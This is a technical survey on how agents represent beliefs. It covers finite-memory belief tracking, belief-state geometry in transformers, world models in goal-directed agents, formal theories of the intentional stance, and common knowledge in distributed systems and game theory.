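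Most of these sets may never occur. The corridor robot has five cells and thus 31 possible sets, but after a reading it can only have {1, 3, 4}, {2, 5}, {3}, {4} or {5}. Keeping track of the current set takes only one bit of memory per hidden state. Most of the computation goes into planning for all the sets that the agent might have later.

No method avoids this much computation in every case. John Reif showed in 1984 that deciding whether a player can be sure of winning a game of incomplete information takes exponential time in the worst case. When both players see everything, simple games of reaching or avoiding certain positions can be decided in polynomial time.

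### What a finite agent can store

A finite agent needs to store only enough information to choose its next action, so it does not have to store its surviving set. Vardhan's 2026 theorem on finite-state reactive agents makes this precise with a finite-memory condition.

The proof matches memory states to groups of histories that require the same outputs for the same later inputs. A machine with m states can distinguish at most m groups, because any two histories that lead to the same state are followed by the same outputs when the later inputs are the same. Conversely, if there are finitely many groups, one can build a machine with one state per group. When a new input arrives, the machine moves to the state for the extended history's group and gives the output that the behaviour requires there. Any history can represent its group, because all histories in the group have the same output requirements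 for later inputs. Ordinary induction on the number of inputs then shows that the machine always gives the right outputs.

The boiler robot needs only three memory states, for "unsure", "type A" and "type B", however long it runs the boiler. If type A came in five colours that made no difference to the valves, the robot would not need to record the colour. An agent that reports whether it has ever received two 1s in a row also needs only three states, because it must remember only whether this has happened and, if not, whether the last input was a 1. But no agent with finitely many memory states can report at every step whether the number of 1s so far is a perfect square. The gaps between squares keep growing, so the agent would have to count ever further.

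Even unlimited memory doesn't always let an agent choose the right action. Suppose an agent must press a button at the last step of a trip and not before. If it knows the trip's length, it can count the steps. If it doesn't, memory won't help, because a press that would be correct on a short trip is a mistake if the trip continues.

Storing exact probabilities can exhaust a finite memory sooner than storing surviving sets. Suppose each reading of the boiler plate is independently correct 90 per cent of the time, and the robot starts undecided between types A and B. Its probability for type A depends on how many more readings of A than of B it has had, and this difference has no upper limit. A robot with finite memory can stop counting at 3 in either direction, which takes seven memory states. At a difference of 3, the probability of the favoured type is 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.1³), or 99.9 per cent.

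An agent can save more memory by recording each part of the environment separately. For each of ten switches, it could record "on", "off" or "unknown", which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible records instead of a number with 309 digits. Such a record cannot express "exactly one of these two switches is on", so the agent has to treat all four combinations of the two as possible. With the safety formula, the agent may then overlook a safe plan but will not mistake a dangerous one for safe, because a plan that is safe for a larger set of possibilities is also safe for any smaller set inside it. Losing a connection between probabilities, however, can make a danger look either more or less likely, so the agent could make either mistake.

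An agent can also write notes in its environment, and a finite machine with unlimited paper can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Randomness can sometimes substitute for memory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes an agent that must take different actions in its first and second states, which look alike. A deterministic agent that reacts only to what it currently sees repeats the same action and never reaches its goal. An agent that chooses at random reaches the goal with probability 1, though no fixed number of steps guarantees it. An agent with one bit of memory can reach it in two steps.

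### Belief states in trained networks

Nobody designs a neural network's memory by hand, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network keeps anything like these records. Most experiments use *hidden Markov models*, in which a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each move. An ideal observer's *belief state* is its posterior over the hidden states. The observer updates it after each symbol, much as the corridor robot with the unreliable sensor did after each reading.

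In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. An observer starts with a probability of one third for each state. With the settings they used, a first A raises the probability of one state to 85 per cent, and a second A raises it to about 97.5 per cent. Other sequences lead to other beliefs, and we can plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about the state. The points form a fractal, and there are infinitely many of them even though the process has only three hidden states.

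The network had four layers and was trained only on sequences of symbols, which it learned to continue. At each position, it passes a list of 64 numbers, called the *residual stream*, from layer to layer. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for the ideal observer's beliefs in these numbers, and found a plane in which the same fractal gradually emerged during training. A regression fitted to only 20 per cent of the data still worked on the other 80 per cent, but when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point.

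For Mess3, however, beliefs and next-symbol predictions contain much the same information. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's internal patterns matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore kept information useful only for predicting later symbols. This information was spread over several layers, and the experiment did not test whether the network computes it by Bayesian updating.

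In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) later studied what happens when there are too many hidden states for a full record. They trained a network on five independent processes. At each step the network saw only one combined symbol, from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing to indicate that the symbol had five parts. A joint record of the beliefs varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate records need only 10. A joint record would need 135 dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variation, but the trained network used 11. The main network had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have held the joint record, but larger networks with 480 gave similar results.

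The networks tended to keep separate records even when this lost information. In one variant, random symbols sometimes replaced the real ones, which made the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. The networks still used about ten dimensions at first, and added more later if the noise was strong enough. Like recording ten switches separately, this saves memory but loses information about how the parts depend on each other. Shai and colleagues mention two studies from 2025, led by Mateusz Piotrowski and Paul Riechers, on how belief geometry arises, but say the mechanisms are only beginning to be understood.

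These were small networks trained on artificial symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which a hidden variable with eight states steered one language model while it wrote documents. A second model learned from the documents without access to the first. A regression fitted to 4,000 new documents and tested on 1,000 more recovered an ideal observer's beliefs from the second model, with some noise. A control model had seen the eight states equally often but could not have learned how one state leads to the next. The regression's R² was only about 0.08 lower for the control, so much of the fit came from recognizing the current state rather than remembering earlier ones.

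Yijia Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary language models can learn to predict a hidden Markov model from a long example in their input. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open models without training them. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. From then on, a regression could recover the ideal beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

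A high score of this kind doesn't prove that a network has learned to keep a record. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of transformers and interacting agents, a regression recovered beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before the network was trained and at least 0.998 afterwards. An untrained network already mixes its recent inputs in so many ways that a regression can recover a good deal of information from it.

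Changing the record is a better test. Balcells and colleagues replaced the internal pattern for one belief with the pattern for another at the last ten positions. The models' predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief, while inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. But a belief also determines the prediction for the next letter, and that part of the record alone might have caused the change. The experiments do not show whether the rest of the record influences later predictions. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

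### World models in agents that pursue goals

The networks in these experiments only predict. An agent that acts must also know what its actions do, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable one does, in the sense that anyone can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. Their agents see the full state of the environment, and their goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

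√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

This is 0.1 when P = 0.5, n = 51 and the agent is perfect. It rises to about 0.14 if the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate.

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets on its own future. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.35 and the agent will try it 20 times. The agent can turn left first and aim for at most k successes, or turn right first and aim for more than k. A perfect agent turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards, because 7 is the smallest k for which at most k successes is more likely than not. The switch at k = 7 gives the estimate 7/20 = 0.35, using only the agent's first move for each k.

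Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on random experience of various lengths and repeated each experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest sequence of subgoals that the agent handled well on average.

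The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next state, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities. It also guarantees little about rare events. For P = 0.001 and n = 51, the error can be more than six times P. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover irreversible damage such as a wrecked boiler. The guarantee that an agent knows its environment is therefore weakest for rare and irreversible accidents, which matter most for safety.

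Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly observe, provided δ is below ½. He also shows that much simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. For example, if a perfect agent prefers to aim for two failures in a row rather than one success, then (1 − p)² is at least p, so the success probability p is at most about 0.38.

The extension holds even if all states look the same and observations carry no information, so it doesn't prove that such agents keep track of hidden states. For the goals that Cifuentes uses, the agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first move carefully and then acting at random. It has to know the transition probabilities to choose that move, but it never has to know which state it is in, and it can reach a goal without noticing. The agent has to know about hidden states because the goals refer to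 them. If the goals referred only to what the agent sees, an agent in an environment where all states look the same could be perfect without knowing anything about the hidden states.

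## Describing a machine as an agent

The theorems about world models assume that someone has given the agent its goals. An observer who meets an unfamiliar machine knows neither its goals nor its beliefs, and its behaviour may fit more than one combination of the two. A robot that turns left at a fork may be looking for the cinema with a map that shows it on the left, or avoiding the cinema with a map that shows it on the right. In Wegner's theory, observers can disagree about a machine because they run different tests, but even two observers who know everything about how it behaves may disagree about what it wants, or whether it wants anything. Its beliefs and goals may therefore be observer-relative in a second sense, in that they depend on the interpretation an observer adopts.

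### Dennett and Searle

The *intentional stance*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* compares it with two alternatives, using a housekeeping robot as the example. In the physical stance, one explains the robot by its physical parts, and in the design stance, by the units its designers worked with, such as its memory. The easiest way to predict where the robot will go when somebody spills milk is usually to assume that it wants a clean floor and has noticed the milk. The same strategy works for a thermostat, and one can use it without deciding whether a thermostat is really an agent, which researchers dispute.

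John Searle applied the term "observer-relative" to computation. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that programs consist only of syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their form, and so cannot by themselves constitute a mind. He adds that syntax depends on an observer, since nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0 until someone assigns it that role. As Preston reconstructs the argument, whether a device computes is observer-relative but whether a mental state has content is not, so computation can never be enough for content. Searle also argued that anything computes under a loose definition, but he thought this argument less fundamental, because someone would have to assign the symbols even under a stricter definition. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) responds to several of his arguments.

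### Success at least once

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a revision of a 2024 paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) present a mathematical theory inspired by Dennett's idea, with proofs in the companion paper. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else built for an unknown purpose. The theorist knows the robot's policy, meaning the probability of each action after every possible series of actions and sensor readings, including series that never occur, and wants to find every combination of beliefs and goals for which that policy would be optimal. The theory assumes that somebody has already decided which physical changes count as readings and actions, and Searle's argument about symbols would apply to that decision.

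In this theory, the robot's policy and its environment are both *transducers*. A transducer consists of

- a probability for each of finitely many outputs, and
- for each output that can occur and each input, another transducer, which describes the behaviour from the next step on.

For example, a lamp that lights up with probability ½ at every step, whatever its input, is a transducer whose successor is always itself.

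This definition has no base case, so nothing satisfies it inductively, and we read it coinductively to cover everything that can keep providing an output and a successor forever. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a transducer is equivalent to a table that gives, for every n, the probability of each series of n + 1 outputs for each series of n inputs. The entries for different lengths must agree, and later inputs must not affect earlier outputs. Like the function f for deterministic machines, the table uses only finite lists, and conditioning it on the first output and input gives the successor. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge they could have derived the same results without coinduction. They chose it because its proofs are elegant and it emphasizes how one transducer turns into the next.

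A *teleo-environment* represents a goal by producing a signal at every step, either "success" or "nothing", along with the sensor reading. The robot receives the reading but not the signal. A policy is *optimal* for a teleo-environment if no other policy gives a higher probability of at least one success, so successes after the first don't count. If the robot's policy is optimal, an observer may attribute to the robot the belief that it is in this environment and the goal of achieving success there. The attributed environment need not resemble the real one, since even a rational agent can be badly mistaken about where it is.

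The probability S of eventual success satisfies the equation

S = (probability of success now) + (probability of no success now) × S′,

where S′ is the average probability of success from the next step on if there is none now. One might want to use this equation as a coinductive definition of S. McGregor and colleagues warn against it, because the equation also holds if S is 1 for every policy and every environment. The greatest solution would therefore make success certain even where it never happens. They instead define S as the limit of the probability of success within n steps, which they calculate by induction on n. This limit is the least solution. Similarly, planning to reach a goal required a least fixed point, so a theory of agents that pursue goals needs induction even if it defines the agents coinductively.

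### Updating on a failure nobody observed

Suppose an observer attributes to a robot a belief and a goal that make its policy optimal. If the observer then takes the obvious next step and updates the attributed belief by Bayes' rule after the robot acts and receives a reading, a rational robot can look irrational.

A delivery robot, for example, has two copies of a letter for Ann and the goal that she receive at least one. The observer takes the robot to be 90 per cent sure that she is at her office all week and 10 per cent sure that she is at home. A copy sent to the right address arrives 95 per cent of the time, and nobody confirms deliveries. The robot sends one copy to the office and, after that copy has had time to arrive, sends the other to Ann's home.

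The plan of sending a copy to each address is optimal. It succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while sending both copies to the office would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, or 0.9 × (1 − 0.05²). But when the robot sends the second copy, it has observed nothing new about where Ann is, so by Bayes' rule it should still be 90 per cent sure that she is at the office. If it believes that and wants a copy to reach her from now on, it should choose the office over her home, because the chance of success is 86 per cent at the office and about 10 per cent at her home.

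The observer can make sense of the robot's choice by also conditioning the attributed belief on the first copy not having reached Ann. The probability that she is at the office and the copy went missing is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability that she is at home is 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.145, gives 31 per cent for the office and 69 per cent for her home, so her home is now the better choice. The robot has no evidence that the first copy did not reach her, and it probably did. But if it did, the second copy makes no difference, so the robot can ignore that case when it chooses an address.

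McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering* because the update depends on the goal as well as the observations. "Filtering" is the usual term for updating beliefs about a changing state step by step. They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible series of actions and readings, the rest of the policy is optimal for the updated environment. The update conditions on that series and on success not having occurred at any step.

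The proof is by contradiction. If another continuation were better after a particular history, a new policy could follow the old one but switch to the better continuation after exactly that history. Since the history can occur without any success, the new policy would be more likely to succeed overall, so the old one would not have been optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove this for one step and extend it to longer histories by ordinary induction. Like the offset in infra-Bayesianism, the extra condition ensures that a plan optimal at the start remains optimal later.

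### An ordinary Bayesian description

An observer who dislikes attributing an imaginary failure to the robot can describe its goal differently. For any teleo-environment, McGregor and colleagues construct a *truncated* version that is the same except that no success can follow the first one. Every policy has the same probability of eventual success in both versions. Their short proof uses coinduction. The two versions agree about the current step. If success occurs now, later steps don't matter. If it doesn't, what remains is again an environment and its truncated version, to which the coinductive hypothesis applies.

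In the truncated version, ordinary Bayesian updating always gives a permissible attribution, provided the policy was optimal among all policies. The letter robot then remains 90 per cent sure that Ann is at the office, but most of that probability belongs to the case in which the first copy arrived and no further success is possible. A second copy sent to the office has about a 4 per cent chance (0.045 × 0.95) of being the first to reach her, and one sent to her home has about a 10 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.95), so the robot sends it to her home. Two observers can therefore agree on everything the robot does, even if one describes it as assuming that it has failed so far and the other as allowing that it has probably succeeded.

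Both descriptions can fail for an agent with limited abilities. The proof needs a policy that switches to a better continuation after a particular history, and an agent with too little memory may be unable to follow such a policy. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to turn off at the second one but has no memory, so the probability q of turning must be the same at every exit. The driver succeeds with probability (1 − q) × q. Tossing a fair coin at each exit (q = ½) gives the highest possible value, ¼.

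After the driver passes the first exit, the updated task is to turn at the next one. The coin-tosser succeeds at this only half the time, while a driver who turns with probability 0.99 at every exit would succeed 99% of the time. The coin-tosser's policy is no longer optimal, even among drivers without memory. Truncation doesn't help, since success can occur only once anyway. An observer can still say that the driver is doing its best at the original task, but not at the updated one.

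The problem can also arise without randomness. In another example, a machine has to take a special starting action and then keep repeating the signals it receives, but it has only as many memory states as there are signals. The best machine of this size also uses one of those states for the starting action, so it gives the wrong response whenever the corresponding signal arrives. After the start, a machine of the same size that almost never took the starting action would do better.

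### A stone that must keep still

A serious objection to such attributions is that they are too easy to make. Every policy is optimal for an environment in which the machine's actions don't affect success. McGregor and colleagues also prove that every deterministic policy is the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment. They construct an environment that gives random readings and has a ¾ chance of success at every step, as long as the machine follows the policy exactly. After any departure, it has no further chance of success. A machine that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs from it at the first step fails with probability ¼, and one that departs later has a smaller but positive chance of failing.

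A stone that always does nothing is uniquely good at a task in which moving even once means failure. An observer may attribute to it the belief that it must keep still. Leike and Hutter constructed a similar hell for AIXI, but they put it in the agent's own prior, while the stone's task exists only in the observer's description.

When the agent has no limits, only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal. A random policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic one by lottery. Its probability of success is the average over the possible draws, so some deterministic policy does at least as well. The absent-minded driver is an exception only because a driver with no memory cannot follow most deterministic policies.

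McGregor and colleagues regard the variety of possible attributions as a strength, because an observer who takes the intentional stance still has choices about how to apply it. They describe the result about deterministic policies as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", since agents have no distinctive behaviour by which a test could recognize them. But they admit that their theory gives no way to rank attributions and lacks an important part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They expect that it will rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suspect the solution lies in bounded rationality, the theory of agents with limited resources.

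Limiting the agent is not enough to remove the trivial attributions. A policy that is optimal among all policies is also optimal within any smaller set that contains it, so the stone's belief remains permissible however many other policies we exclude. Requiring the belief to update consistently doesn't help either, because the stone faces the same task after every step. Restricting the environments would be more promising, because the environment that singles out a policy has to contain a complete copy of it. Anyone who describes that environment has already described the machine and learns nothing from the attributed belief.

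Knowing more about the agent's goals can also narrow the choice. Richens and colleagues could recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's actions because they had set it many different goals. Looking inside the machine may help less. In 2021, Virgo, Martin Biehl and McGregor studied when a machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. McGregor and colleagues report that the conditions for this are fairly weak and that the interpretations are not unique.

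Even a sensible attribution leaves out how the agent represents its beliefs. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The two beliefs are true in exactly the same worlds, so their theory cannot distinguish them. Like a description that assumes logical omniscience, such a description does not explain why an agent hesitates or reasons incorrectly.

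### Agent or device?

An observer could also rank descriptions by their probability. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system either as a *device*, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, by the function it optimizes. They use Bayes' rule to calculate a subjective probability that the system is an agent rather than a device, based only on its behaviour, and illustrate the method with the paths of an object in a simple grid world.

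In a hypothetical example of such a calculation, an object on a grid takes ten steps, each straight towards a lamp, which someone moves after the fifth. A device that chooses one of four directions at random would do this about once in a million times. An agent that wants to reach the lamp and steps towards it 90 per cent of the time would do this all ten times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Even if the observer initially thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the object was the agent rather than the random device, the odds after the ten steps would be about 3,700 to 1 in favour of the agent.

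But a device could also follow the rule "if the lamp is to the right, step right; if it is above, step up", and so on, with the same rate of error. The two hypotheses, agent and simple device, predict the ten steps equally well, so the evidence leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The observer could then put a wall in front of the lamp. An agent would be expected to find a way round it, while the simple device would get stuck. If the object goes round the wall, however, a longer rule that also covers walls will fit its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues regard their theorem as a challenge to the idea that one can in principle tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

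The Bayesian comparison can still be useful despite the theorem, because it needs only different prior probabilities, not behaviour that is impossible for a device. An observer who gives long lists of rules a low prior will soon prefer to describe the object as wanting to reach the lamp. As with Solomonoff's mixture, however, this preference depends on the language used for the descriptions. A language with a single word for "step towards the lamp, and go round any walls" makes the device as easy to describe as the agent.

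## Agents that reason about each other

An observer can attribute beliefs to a stone or a delivery robot without considering what it believes about the observer. When two agents share an environment, a complete world has to include the beliefs of both, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. This nesting has no natural end, so coinduction looks like a good way to model it.

### Common knowledge

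Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes. Bob reasons the same way, so both answer yes the second time. Without the announcement, both would answer no every time.

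Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why the announcement helps. Alice already knew that someone was muddy, but she did not know that Bob knew it, because he might have been the only muddy one. If p is the statement that someone is muddy, Ep means that everyone knows p, E²p means that everyone knows Ep, and so on. Before the father speaks, Ep holds but E²p does not. A statement p is *common knowledge* if Eⁿp holds for every n. A public announcement makes p common knowledge because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does.

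The children do not learn infinitely many facts one at a time. Halpern and Moses describe them as entering a state in which each child knows both that someone is muddy and that they are all in this state. If we treat p as the set of worlds where it is true, and let E(Y) be the set of worlds where everyone knows that the actual world is in Y, then common knowledge of p is the greatest fixed point of the rule

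F(X) = E(p ∩ X).

The least fixed point is empty. Nobody can know something that is true in no world, so E(∅) = ∅, and a calculation that starts from the empty set always returns the empty set.

To prove that p is common knowledge, it is enough to find a set of worlds Q that contains the actual world and meets one condition. At every world in Q, everyone must know that p is true and that the world is in Q. Here Q could be the set of worlds where the father has just made his announcement. This is the coinduction rule, because the condition implies that Q ⊆ F(Q). Halpern and Moses call it the "induction rule" because they justify it by using induction on n to show that Eⁿp holds throughout Q.

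Ordinary common knowledge can be defined coinductively, as a greatest fixed point, but it does not need coinduction. Everyone knows a collection of facts exactly when everyone knows each of them, so the greatest fixed point is the intersection of all the finite levels (everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on). In the equivalent inductive definition, p is common knowledge at a world if it is true in every world reachable from there in finitely many steps, where each step goes from one world to another that some member of the group cannot tell apart from it.

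In 1988, Jon Barwise distinguished three views of common knowledge: an infinite list of levels, a fixed point, and a shared situation from which the levels follow. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) traces the fixed-point view to Harman (1977) and, implicitly, to Aumann (1976). *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025) describes a version of the shared-situation view that goes back to David Lewis. It requires a state of affairs, such as the announcement, that gives people reasons to believe things about each other's reasons. People can have these reasons without having drawn the conclusions, so this version suits finite agents better than one that requires them to know infinitely many things.

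Constructive logicians have another reason to avoid the list, which is hard or impossible to treat constructively according to *Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* (2020). The paper instead uses a stronger version of common knowledge that has a short, finite description.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", B sends an acknowledgement, A acknowledges that, and so on until the messenger fails to arrive.

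Let world n be the one where exactly n messages arrive. A cannot tell world 0 from world 1, because he hears nothing back in either. B cannot tell world 1 from world 2, A cannot tell 2 from 3, and so on. Let p be "the first message arrived", which is true in every world except 0. Starting with all worlds and applying F repeatedly gives

{0, 1, 2, …} → {2, 3, 4, …} → {3, 4, 5, …} → {4, 5, 6, …} → …

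Each round removes another world, and every world is eventually removed. The greatest fixed point is therefore empty, so p is not common knowledge no matter how many messages arrive.

A simultaneous attack would require common knowledge. Suppose the generals follow fixed rules under which neither ever attacks alone. Whenever both attack, each knows from his own action that the other is attacking. Both generals therefore know that they are both attacking in every world where they do, which makes the attack common knowledge in all those worlds. But Halpern and Moses prove that when messages can always fail, the generals can gain common knowledge only of what would also have become common knowledge if no message had arrived. So if the generals do not attack when they hear nothing, they never attack.

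An older proof uses only induction on the number of messages. Suppose k messages are not enough for an attack but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the receiver has to attack even if the message is lost. But then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

It is impossible to guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too. A high probability is much easier to achieve. For example, A could send ten messengers and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger has an independent 10 per cent chance of capture, the probability that A attacks alone is one in ten billion. A general who maximizes expected value can accept this risk, but one who demands certainty is as helpless as the boiler robot with an unreliable plate.

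Reliable messengers do not solve the problem if their timing is uncertain. Suppose a message from Alice reaches Bob either immediately or after exactly one second, and does not state when she sent it. After one second, Alice knows that Bob has it. But Bob cannot tell whether it came immediately, so he must wait another second before he is sure that Alice knows. Each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes her one more second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it. Shortening the delay to a nanosecond would not change this. If they share a clock and Alice writes the sending time on the message, however, they have common knowledge after one second. Common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same moment, and the clock makes that possible.

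Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact can become common knowledge in practical computer systems or even among people, because timing is always somewhat uncertain. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that common knowledge in a system with finitely many states is equivalent to some finite level, which the agents cannot reach either, so the infinite number of levels is not the obstacle. Fagin and colleagues suggest either modelling time more coarsely, so that nearly simultaneous events count as simultaneous, or asking for a weaker kind of coordination.

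### Where the list of levels fails

The fixed point and the list can differ when coordination is weaker. *Eventual* common knowledge replaces "everyone knows" with "everyone knows at some time". Suppose every messenger between the generals happens to get through, forever, and let p be "A is in favour of attacking". After n messages, the generals have reached Eⁿp, so every level on the list holds at some time.

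Yet p is not eventual common knowledge under the greatest-fixed-point definition. If it were, B would know this at some time, say after receiving five messages. Then p would also be eventual common knowledge if B's next reply were lost and nothing arrived afterwards, because B could not tell the difference. In that case A would also have to know this at some time, so we could remove another message, and so on. Eventually p would have to be eventual common knowledge even when no message arrives, which is impossible because B then never learns p.

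Infinitely many facts can each hold at some time without ever all holding at once. The rule can therefore remove more worlds even after all the finite rounds, as in the earlier system with branches of every length. One could still define the complement by transfinite induction, but the finite levels alone cannot replace the fixed point.

Halpern and Moses choose the fixed point because it matches what designers want to guarantee, for example that whenever one computer has settled on a value, the others will eventually settle on the same one. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) similarly matches common, eventual and time-bounded common knowledge to different kinds of coordination, with a greatest fixed point for each. This is the strongest argument so far for using greatest fixed points to describe what agents know.

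### Programs that refer to knowledge

Protocol designers sometimes write instructions that mention knowledge directly, such as "keep sending the message until you know that it has arrived". *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) gives the example of a sender that must transmit one bit to a receiver over a line that may lose signals but does not alter them. The sender keeps sending the bit until it knows that the receiver knows it. Once the receiver knows the bit, it keeps sending acknowledgements until it knows that the sender knows this.

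To follow these instructions, the receiver must work out what it knows when a 1 arrives. The program never produces a case where a 1 arrives and the sender's bit is 0, so the receiver can rule that case out and conclude that the bit is 1. If it had to consider every combination of values, it would not know the bit. The set of possible worlds therefore depends on what the program does, which depends on what the agents know, which in turn depends on the set of possible worlds.

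The circularity causes no problem in this example. Before the receiver gets a signal, either bit is possible, so it cannot send an acknowledgement. When the sender gets an acknowledgement, it therefore knows that the receiver knows the bit, and it stops sending. The receiver never finds out whether its acknowledgements arrived, so it keeps sending them forever.

Other programs have more than one consistent interpretation. Suppose an agent cannot see a variable x, which starts at 0. It may set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. If we assume that x can only ever be 0 or 1, the agent knows that x is not 3 but cannot rule out 1. It may therefore set x to 1 but not to 3, which is consistent with the assumption. Assuming that x can only ever be 0 or 3 is consistent for the same reason.

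A program may also have no consistent interpretation. An example is the single instruction "if you know that x is not 1, set it to 1". If x can never be 1, the agent knows this and sets x to 1. If x can be 1, the agent does not know that x isn't 1, so it never sets x to 1. The robot in Levesque's logic had the same difficulty when all it knew was "If I do not know that there is a door ahead, then there is one". As more states become reachable, the agent knows less and may therefore do less, so the rule is not monotone and may have no fixed point.

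Knapp and colleagues recover a monotone rule by tracking two sets of states, those the program must be able to reach and those not yet shown to be unreachable. Each round can only add states to the first set and remove states from the second. For the program with two interpretations, the sets stay at {0} and {0, 1, 3}, so the rule does not determine whether the program can reach states 1 and 3.

In another of their examples, the agent may always set x to 1, may set it to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and may set it to 2 if it knows that x is not 3. Here the calculation reaches a definite answer. Since x can be 1, the agent never knows that x is not 1, so x can never be 3. The agent therefore knows that x is not 3, so x can be 2. This method gives a *least* fixed point, because the result contains only the conclusions that follow from the rules.

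### A space of all types

In game theory, the regress usually concerns what players believe rather than what they know. A standard device, due to John Harsanyi, gives each player a *type*, which specifies the player's beliefs about the other players' strategies and types. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose left or right. Ann, who has type α, believes that Bob will choose left and has type β. Bob, who has type β, believes that Ann will choose left and has type α. These two type definitions determine what both players believe at every level.

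A list of two types leaves out most of the beliefs that Ann and Bob might have. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, describe a space with enough types by two equations:

T_a ≅ P(S_b × T_b),

T_b ≅ P(S_a × T_a).

Here S_a and S_b are the players' sets of strategies, T_a and T_b are their sets of types, and P(Y) is the collection of possible beliefs about Y. In the simplest version, a belief is the set of possibilities the player has not ruled out. The sign ≅ means that types and beliefs correspond one to one.

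A state is a pair of a strategy and a type. The equations have solutions only if P leaves out some sets of states, for example by admitting only finite ones. If P included every set and Bob had three states, Ann would need 2³ = 8 types, one for each set of Bob's states. She would then have at least eight states, so Bob would need at least 2⁸ = 256 types, but three states allow him at most three. Having infinitely many states doesn't help, because by Cantor's theorem every set has more subsets than members.

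With a suitable restriction, the canonical solution is a final coalgebra. A coalgebra here is a space of types with a rule that gives each type its beliefs about strategies and types. It is *final* if every such space maps into it in exactly one way that preserves beliefs. Types that remain indistinguishable however far one unfolds their beliefs map to the same point, so the final space contains every pattern of beliefs once.

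If every type must consider at least one of the other player's types possible, the least solution is empty, because the first type would need another type to already exist. Coinduction is therefore a natural way to define the space of types, but the space can also be built in stages, starting with beliefs about strategies, then adding beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. One infinite sequence of stages is enough for some kinds of belief, but if beliefs are finite sets, the construction needs a second infinite sequence after the first.

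According to Abramsky and Zvesper, Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet were the first to construct a universal space for general probabilistic beliefs. They did not use coalgebras, but Larry Moss and Ignacio Viglizzo later used final coalgebras to clarify and generalize the construction.

### Beliefs that no model can include

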